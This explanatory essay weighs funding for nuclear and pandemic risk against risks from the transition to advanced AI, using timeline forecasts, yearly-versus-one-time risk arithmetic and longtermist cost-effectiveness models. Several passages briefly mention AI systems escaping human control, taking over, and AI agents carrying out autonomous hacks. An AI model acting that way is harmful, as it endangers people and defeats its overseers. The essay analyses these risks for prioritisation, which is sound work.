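# Dividing attention between present-day catastrophic risks and the transition to advanced AI

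## What is being divided, and between which risks?

Money, skilled people and political attention are scarce, so anyone who wants to prevent disasters has to decide how to divide them among different risks. Present-day catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic, could kill very many people in any year, even without advanced AI. Other risks arise during the transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI systems match and then exceed people at most work, and societies adapt or fail to adapt. Governments and philanthropists choose between these risks whether or not they describe the choice that way. People in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good, debate the choice openly and were early funders of AI safety.

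Suppose a foundation has $100 million and four applicants. A nuclear-risk group wants to improve crisis hotlines between nuclear powers. A pandemic-defence group wants to detect new pathogens earlier and stockpile protective equipment. A charity wants to buy malaria nets, and an AI safety institute wants to hire researchers who study how to keep very capable AI systems under human control. The charity can count its nets and estimate how many deaths they prevent, but nobody can observe a war that a hotline prevented. Past pandemics give a rough idea of how often bad ones occur, while the AI institute is trying to prevent an event that has never happened. Giving each applicant $25 million, though it looks neutral, makes sense only if the last dollar does roughly as much good in all four places, and the board has no reason yet to believe that.

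### What is scarce

Money is the simplest resource to handle. The board can split it to the dollar, reallocate it next year, or invest it and spend it in 2035.

Skilled people are much less mobile. A virologist cannot take over an arms-control negotiation when a board changes its priorities, and a new specialist needs years of training. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. So today's supply of experts depends partly on what funders did a decade ago. That supply is small. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer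 than work on climate change. Where so few people can do the work, an extra $10 million may raise salaries before it produces any extra research.

Officials' time is even harder to reallocate, because nobody can store it and a foundation cannot simply buy it. A legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, and a minister who spends a week on AI does not spend that week on vaccine stockpiles. After a crisis, responding to it may fill the whole calendar. But one official is often responsible for several of these dangers, so a week on emergency planning may help with more than one.

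It is unclear whether the amount of public concern is fixed. Campaigners on different risks compete if people who start worrying about AI stop worrying about poverty, but they help each other if alarm about one danger makes people more willing to listen to warnings about another. Only evidence about how people respond can settle which of these happens.

### Three disputes that people merge

Arguments about the split often treat three separate disputes as one.

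Within AI, the dispute is over how to divide attention between present harms and the dangers of advanced AI. Present harms are damage done by systems already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives two examples: racial bias in algorithms that rate prisoners for parole, and data breaches that followed a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital. For advanced AI, 80,000 Hours describes a future in which humanity loses control to highly intelligent AIs, or in which a small group uses AI to take unprecedented power and keep it. Outcomes like these are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and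 funders whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits whose main fear is existential risk has come close to monopolising the term "AI safety". In its ordinary sense, the term would also cover present harms, such as a parole algorithm that keeps the wrong people in prison.

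A different dispute is over whether to prioritise advanced AI or catastrophes that could happen without it, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Both sides accept that it can be worth paying to prevent a disaster that will probably not happen this year. They disagree about how likely each disaster is, when it might come and how far money can change the odds. The two groups of risks also overlap. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI that excelled only at biotechnology research could make it easier to develop dangerous pathogens. The pandemic-defence group seeking the foundation's money may therefore be working on an AI risk without saying so.

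Another dispute is between humanitarian causes and all catastrophe prevention, with or without AI. Humanitarian causes aim to relieve suffering happening now, from problems such as disease, hunger, poverty and war. The nuclear specialist and the AI researcher are on the same side here, because both ask the foundation to slightly reduce the probability of a much larger loss instead of saving people who will otherwise die of malaria this year. They have to answer objections about how certain the benefits are and what the living owe to people who may never exist.

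Somebody can consistently take different sides in these disputes. A pandemic specialist might think that preventing catastrophes deserves more money than malaria nets do, and also that too much of the catastrophe money goes to AI. An argument that works in one dispute may therefore be irrelevant to another. A critic who proves that biased algorithms deserve more attention than superintelligence has said nothing about nuclear weapons. An AI researcher who answers the malaria charity with a graph of AI progress has addressed timing, but the charity may have been objecting that an AI takeover is conjectural while children certainly have malaria.

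### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

The two sides of the dispute within AI are usually called "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these words combine at least four questions and that writers shift from one to another. One of their examples is a 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly when AI is much more advanced.

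Debating when advanced AI will arrive can obscure other disagreements about it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

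Their first dimension, *capabilities*, is how advanced an AI system has to be before the problem arises. The parole algorithm needs only existing software, while loss of control to AI needs systems well beyond today's. An AI that helps someone design a pathogen lies somewhere between. Nuclear war needs no AI at all, so this dimension makes sense for sorting AI research but doesn't fit half of the foundation's applicants. The remaining dimensions carry over more easily.

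*Impacts* concerns how far into the future the consequences reach, and on this measure the parole algorithm may count as a long-term concern. Its immediate harm is to particular prisoners, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current systems perpetuate could have irreversible effects on inequality. The University of Cambridge article even suggests that bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. Unsophisticated technology would then have long-lasting effects. A nuclear war could likewise start tomorrow and still shape the world generations later. People who merge capabilities with impacts tend to overlook such cases, and the two researchers say that most of their own work falls in this neglected area.

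*Certainty* is how well people understand a problem. Malaria scores very high. People know what nuclear weapons do but have a poor idea of how likely they are to be used. Specialists dispute both how humans might lose control to AI and how likely that is. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known complaint that worrying about advanced AI is premature, comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot.

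*Extremity* is the size of the possible harm. Nuclear war and loss of control to AI rank near the top. A biased parole decision ranks far lower, though the harm from many such decisions adds up. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gave extremity as a reason for its interest in advanced AI, saying that it cared more, all else equal, about developments that would affect more people and do so more deeply.

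Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two meanings of "term", and certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a topic. They suggest that tension between those two motives may be a central driver of the split between the camps, since the largest possible harms tend to be the least understood. Moral and factual beliefs also divide researchers. Someone who thinks that the worst-off come first will probably study AI and global justice, however certain or extreme the harms are. Someone who expects very fast progress will find preparation more urgent than someone who expects decades of warning. The claim about a central driver is an informed guess, because the work is conceptual and did not measure how many researchers hold each belief.

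The University of Cambridge article proposes a middle way of studying the effects AI might have five to fifteen years ahead. Problems in that period are close enough to current trends for useful preparation, but far enough off that they have not become entrenched. The period is a middle ground only if advanced AI is more than fifteen years away, and a number of forecasters now think it will arrive within five.

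### Why the question presses in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR, an independent research group that tests AI systems, published the result of an 11-week study inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the finding alongside a series of high-profile hacks carried out earlier in the year by AI agents acting autonomously, after which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. Forecasts range from automated coding in 2027 or 2028 to general AI around 2050. A grant that takes five years to produce results may produce them after the transition if the early dates are right, while the late dates would mean more than twenty years of nuclear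 and pandemic risk before it.

The evidence for a speed-up is better than the evidence for its size. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a composite capability index grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which real work often lacks. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating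 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

AI timelines assign probabilities to the years in which advanced AI might arrive. They are hard to compare because people are forecasting different events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the AI commentator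 Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gives odds on that same event.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most popular milestone and the vaguest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means human-level cognition across the full range of abilities. He would test for it by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His estimate in December 2025 was five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has also raised his odds, according to Inc. Russia. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on grading such predictions, Lee (2026) complains that the annual *State of AI Report* forecasts "AGI 2027" without defining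 AGI at all. Lee contrasts the report with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and practised forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as a system that can beat a professional in the top tenth of the field at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Ord uses "transformative AI" for systems that could take over the world if their aims were wrong, and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

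| Forecast | Event | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (thezvi), November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
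| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg, in Inc. Russia, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Ord, in Forethought, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| LEAP panel, in Lee, April–May 2026 | AGI, on LEAP's definition | Median 2050 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread, since a company could automate its own research well before AI was cheap and reliable enough to meet LEAP's definition. They don't explain all of it. Automating all white-collar work is about as demanding a milestone as LEAP's, yet the two forecasts for it are still about twenty years apart.

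There are two reasons to give the late date less weight. The LEAP panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, and similar forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. For example, most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI reached that level in April. But Todd also finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now.

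The early dates also have weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, so its redactions limit their evidence too. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4%. They may have learned something important since, or their model may be unreliable, and either way a narrow range of dates would be hard to justify. Mother Jones adds that many premises behind the most alarming predictions remain hotly contested. Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In an online survey of 103 of them in October, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes, 22% said that it does and 52% said that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to carry much weight,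 but the results do not support claims of a consensus.

The foundation therefore needs more than a date to set its budget; it needs a view on three claims. The first is that people can compare, on a common scale, a danger that returns every year, a change that the world goes through once and a disease that is killing children this week. The second is that the same institutions can address both present-day catastrophic risks and the transition to advanced AI, in which case some of the $100 million would buy protection against both. The third is that the AI safety community loses allies, recruits or influence when it seems not to care about other suffering.

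## How can a yearly risk be compared with a one-time transition?

The foundation's nuclear applicant works on a danger that returns every year, while the AI institute works on one that the world may face only once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these two patterns in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a state risk as one that builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Until somebody can deflect asteroids, for example, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes with a change from one condition to another, and its size does not depend in any simple way on how long the change takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger and knowing where the mines are would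 help much more.

Nuclear war is a state risk, because it could happen in any year in which rival states hold large arsenals. The creation of superintelligence is probably a transition risk. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts them as a step risk, another term for a transition risk, because they arrive with a new technology. But once the tools are cheap, each year gives somebody another chance to misuse them, so for budgeting, the risk is much more like that of nuclear war.

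### Adding up the years

Let r be the chance of a disaster in any one year. The world gets through that year with probability 1 − r. If r never changes and one year's luck has no effect on the next, the world gets through T years with probability (1 − r)^T. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^T

If the yearly risk r were 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of disaster would be about 2.5% over 5 years, 4.9% over 10 and 22% over 50.

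Suppose T is the number of years until a successful AI transition, after which the danger ends. If AI arrives in 50 years, the risk of war before then is 22%. If it arrives in 5, the risk is 2.5%. The chance of war this year is 0.5% in both cases, and the total is lower with the earlier date only because it covers fewer years. The earlier date also removes most of the benefit of permanently lowering the yearly risk, r. A programme that cut r from 0.5% to 0.4% would lower the total by about 4 percentage points over 50 years, but by only half a point over 5.

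Nobody knows T, and the forecasts of AI's arrival run from next year to beyond mid-century. The way to handle this is to work out the risk for each possible date and then average the results, weighting each by its probability:

| Years until the transition | Probability of that date | Chance of disaster first | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.5% | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% | 2.0 points |
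| 30 | 30% | 14.0% | 4.2 points |
| All dates | 100% | | 6.6% |

A board that used only the middle date would estimate the nuclear risk at 4.9% and miss a quarter of the total. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the 30-year case, which has a probability of only 30%, so somebody who expects AI soon should still consider the chance of being wrong.

To compare this with the transition risk, the board has to count the same outcome for both. A 5% chance of a war that kills a hundred million people is not comparable with a 5% chance of extinction. Suppose both figures refer to the same outcome, and the transition is 10 years away and carries a 10% risk. The probability of avoiding that outcome from either source is then 0.951 × 0.9, or about 86%. Removing the yearly risk entirely would raise that to 90%, and removing the transition risk would raise it to 95%. These figures don't show how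 much $25 million would reduce either risk.

### If the yearly risk rises before the transition

The formula treats every year as equally dangerous, but AI could make the last years before the transition worse than today. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely, and that capable AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why the danger might peak and then fall. AI could help people design pathogens before it helps anyone deploy defences against them. A state that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power from superintelligence also has a reason to fight while it still can. That reason disappears once one country has won, or once several have used advanced AI to negotiate a stable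 division of power.

Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5% until the last three years before the transition, and 2% in each of those three. The total risk over ten years is then 9.1%, compared with 4.9% if the yearly risk stayed at 0.5%. If the transition comes after five years instead of ten, the total falls only to 6.8%, because the three years of higher risk still occur. Halving the wait therefore cuts the total by about a quarter, when it would cut it by about half if the yearly risk were constant. So the argument that early AI makes other dangers matter less is weakest for the dangers that AI makes worse, which include war and pandemics.

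AI could also lower some of these risks. Forethought points out that a very sudden leap in AI might leave a rival no time to start a war, and that a very slow one would leave time for treaties. AI could also strengthen biological defences. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether medical advances from systems just short of human level might make those last years safer. He thinks a large fall in deaths is unlikely to come quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then must reach people worldwide. Bioweapons, drone swarms and a major war could raise deaths much faster. He concludes that if the world's death rate changes sharply around that time, it will more likely rise. These are all arguments about mechanisms. Nobody has measured how much AI has changed the yearly probability of a great-power war, and both the 2% above and the 0.5% are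 illustrative.

### If the other risks survive the transition

The calculation also leaves out any risk after the transition, as though success there ended every other danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* says, almost as a matter of definition, that a superintelligence sharing human goals would pose no danger itself and would be powerful enough to remove the rest. That may be true of a single system to which everyone defers, but it is much less obvious if several governments own very capable AI systems and keep their nuclear weapons. The same paper describes a worse possibility, in which hardware becomes so cheap that anybody can build a superintelligence on a personal computer. The yearly risk after the transition could then be very high.

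Suppose the transition comes in year 10 and only halves the yearly risk, from 0.5% to 0.25%. The total risk over 50 years is then 14%, which is well below the 22% without the transition but nearly three times the 4.9% that the simple formula gives. A treaty or warning system that still worked after the transition would continue to be worth its cost.

### If a smaller catastrophe damages the transition

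Most wars and pandemics, even terrible ones, would leave survivors who would still have to manage advanced AI. A calculation that counts only extinction gives such disasters almost no weight, but they could change how the transition goes.

War would make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous mainly by destroying cooperation. Governments that want to slow a dangerous AI project, or to check that a rival has slowed its own, need negotiators, inspectors and some trust in each other. After a war they would have less of all three and more reason to rush a military system into use. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that milder shocks could also encourage haste, since a society suffering badly from climate change might be "desperate to try anything", including a technology it would otherwise have delayed. A severe pandemic could have similar effects if it killed experts,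 left employers so short of workers that they automated in a hurry, or led governments to take emergency powers and keep them. Forethought adds that a disaster that killed billions might leave survivors less democratic, less cooperative and less open to moral argument. Even if they kept control of AI, they might use it to build a worse society.

In an invented example, the AI transition carries a 10% risk in peacetime and a 20% risk after a nuclear war, and the chance of such a war in the ten years before the transition is 4.9%. The chance of war then adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk from AI. If one in a hundred such wars killed everyone, the direct risk of extinction from war would be about 0.05 percentage points. On these assumptions, about nine-tenths of an AI safety funder's reason to care about nuclear war is its effect on the transition.

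The doubling is a guess, and it could be argued that the risk would fall instead. A war could destroy chip factories and give safety researchers another decade. A limited war might frighten governments into building the institutions needed to manage AI. Still, anyone who relies on those benefits has to explain why the survivors would use the extra time well.

### What the published estimates are worth

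The best-known estimates of these risks are the philosopher Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. These figures are his own judgements after reading the evidence on each danger. The AI figure already assumes that people will work hard to reduce the risk, so it is not an estimate of the risk if funders ignored the problem. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI.

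The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to find out whether other informed people would agree. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, exchanged arguments and had incentives to persuade each other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

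| Estimate | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |

The experts put the risk from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. But both groups rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. That ratio matters more than the absolute probabilities to someone dividing a budget, so the two groups would give similar advice on these two risks. Ord's ratio is 100 to 1, which may be partly because his figures also include permanent disasters that leave people alive.

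The tournament's experts gave a median estimate of 8% for a less extreme outcome, in which a nuclear war by 2100 kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 4%. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates come to about 0.1% and 0.05% a year. If either group is right, the 0.5% in the worked example is five to ten times too high for a war on that scale.

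Surveys of AI researchers don't establish how large the one-time risk is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites one from 2014 with an average answer of 18% for an existential catastrophe from human-level AI, and a later one with a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was also 5%. When the question asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. An outcome cannot be less likely than one of the ways of reaching it, so the wording of the questions must have affected at least some of the answers.

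The estimates are weak for other reasons too. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against past cases. People who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts in its risks, which may raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and they have since badly underestimated AI progress, so their estimates may be too low. Very few people have practice telling a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk, yet a budget based on expected deaths would change tenfold between the two.

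Forethought's two forecasters estimated the chance of a civilisation-damaging catastrophe, other than an AI or human takeover, over roughly the next century. One put it at 3% if AI fully automates its own research by 2027 and 5% if that happens only by 2045. The other put it at 1.5% and 4.5%. Waiting 18 more years therefore adds 2 or 3 percentage points, or between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year. One of the two describes the numbers as "illegible guesses", and both say that estimates made on another day could have changed their overall ranking of the dates. The numbers are useful mainly for showing that both forecasters believe a longer wait means more exposure.

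### What a year of delay costs

Besides predicting T, governments and companies could try to change it. A year's delay gives researchers another year to make AI safe, but it also exposes the world to another year of other catastrophic risks. In 2014 Bostrom judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk, which made time for preparation valuable. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* record a doubt from Kenzi Amodei, who pointed to the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that might explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. If humanity has yet to face that obstacle, waiting may be less safe than it looks.

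*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the risk of building advanced AI sooner with the risk of waiting. It guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. From Ord's figures it puts the state risks at 0.003% a year, so a year of delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. Ord's estimates for other dangerous technologies add up to about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year if spread evenly. Including them weakens the case for delay, but they are still far smaller than one percentage point a year. The result depends almost entirely on the estimate of one point a year, which comes from a guess that making AI safe would take about 50 years. If a year of research removed only a twentieth of a point, the same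 calculation would favour building AI sooner.

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) turns the trade-off into a rule. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and then the launch has to go well. Waiting lowers the first probability and raises the second. Their product is highest when the launch's chance of success is growing, in proportion, exactly as fast as background dangers are killing off the chance of getting there. Let h be the yearly background risk of extinction and k the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the AI risk. The best moment to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to:

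h / (h + k)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk shrinks by 10% a year, the break-even AI risk is about 1%. At any higher AI risk, humanity should wait.

Binder also shows why one country might launch advanced AI at a higher risk than humanity as a whole should accept. A government thinks about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, then under the formula it should launch once the AI risk is down to about 9%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 5% could therefore backfire by leading that government to launch immediately, at five times the risk that humanity should accept. So the nuclear applicant can argue, without counting war deaths, that governments that feel safer have less reason to gamble on AI.

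### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts the deaths of people now alive, which extinction calculations leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of the causes, including ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, because a patient who refuses the operation will still die, but more slowly.

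His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence let everybody keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

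The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom next lets the AI risk shrink while people wait. His solution is very close to Binder's. The death rate is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch and 1/1,400 after it. The best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to the difference between those two rates, divided by the sum of the present death rate and the rate of safety progress. His formula gives these waiting times:

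| Yearly fall in the AI risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The waits are longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it is very fast, it soon finishes.

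Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait, because it shrinks the value of those extra centuries. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 11. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. He also expects safety research to speed up once engineers have the finished system, and to slow down again when they have solved the easier problems. So he favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A rise in war or bioweapon risk at that stage would shorten the best pause, though doubling the death rate has only a modest effect in his model.

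He does not present this as a policy. Nobody controls the date, and an attempt to impose a pause could drive the work into secret military programmes, or let computing power build up and make later progress more abrupt. Old, sick and poor people would also gain more from an early launch than young and comfortable people would, so no single date suits everyone.

Haggstrom, who fears that the race towards superintelligence will kill him before he is 65, strongly opposes the paper. He reads it as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Averaging raises a more technical problem. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of the population that dies. The simple test would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 96% of everyone alive, since the survivors' 1,400 years would bring the average to 56. Bostrom's later models reduce this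 problem by valuing extra years less for people who already have many. But the adjustment he takes from health economics lowers the simple test's limit only from 97% to about 93%.

The comparison also depends on the assumed alternative to superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. If medicine has a fair chance of producing one on its own, his waiting times are too short.

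The largest omission is that Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist and leaves an analysis based on existential risk for later work. If safety improves by 10% a year, his formula gives an acceptable AI risk of 19%, while Binder's gives about 1%. Nearly all of that gap arises because Binder uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an individual dies. The foundation's board cannot choose between the two by getting better forecasts, because the choice depends on whether the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone now living, and by how much.

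## How much depends on the weight given to future generations?

A disaster that killed everybody would end about 8.2 billion lives and prevent any future generations from being born. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, treats that second loss as enormous. Whether the foundation's board must accept longtermism before it funds catastrophe prevention depends largely on what else the money could buy.

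### The longtermist argument

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further than ordinary longtermism by claiming that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They apply this claim to career choices and to decisions about money that could go to any cause, which includes the foundation's $100 million.

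"The Case for Strong Longtermism" starts with a benchmark for helping people soon. Malaria nets saved a life for about $4,000 when the paper was written, so $100 saved 0.025 lives. The paper then estimates how many people are still to come. Its most restricted estimate is 10^14, or a hundred trillion, which is the total if humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, and each century holds ten billion lives. Its main estimate, 10^24, allows for settling space and for conscious digital minds. This is an average over many possible futures, and the largest of them dominate it. Even a 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way would add 10^32 lives to the average.

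A huge future matters to the board only if a grant can affect it, but the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that would last a very long time once the world entered them. A grant that changes the chance of entering such a condition could affect the far future. Extinction is the obvious example, and permanent rule by a superintelligence, or by a dictator who controls one, could be another.

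The last step is to estimate what money can do. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century, and they assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. So $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics:

| What $100 buys | Lives saved if 10^24 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
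|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety work clearly beats bed nets, and its figure has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their conclusion would fail if the risk from AI were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, because $100 would then save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate. They think it would be unreasonable to believe all of this at once, but accept that this is contentious.

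They also argue that an AI takeover could matter even to people who think a life that never begins is no loss because nobody exists to suffer it. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for those who die. But if a large population still existed under AI rule, those people could have better or worse lives.

### The break-even calculation

The board can also test the case for AI work without counting anybody unborn. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives about $5,500 as the average cost of saving a life through the nets that it funded in 2022–2024. At that rate $1 billion would save about 182,000 lives. To save as many on average among the 8.2 billion people now alive, $1 billion spent on catastrophe prevention must lower the chance of everyone dying by:

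182,000 / 8,200,000,000 = 0.0022%

That is 0.0022 percentage points, or about 1 in 45,000. For a grant of $25 million, the break-even cut is about 1 in 1.8 million.

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.001 points falls short of this. A cut of that size would save 82,000 living people on average, fewer than half as many as nets would. But they deliberately used a low estimate of the risk. If the risk from AI is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of researchers, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, the cut is 0.05 points. That would save about 4 million people, over 20 times as many as nets would. So even if the board ignores future generations completely, it could prefer either grant, depending on how large it thinks the risk is and how much it thinks the money would reduce it.

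Applicants may also overestimate what they can achieve. If the board suspects that their estimates are ten times too high, it should ask for a claimed cut ten times as large:

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Break-even cut per $1 billion | Claimed cut needed if claims are ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.2 billion | 0.0022 points | 0.022 points |
| The living and one more generation of equal size | 16.4 billion | 0.0011 points | 0.011 points |
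| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted future | 100 trillion | 0.00000018 points | 0.0000018 points |

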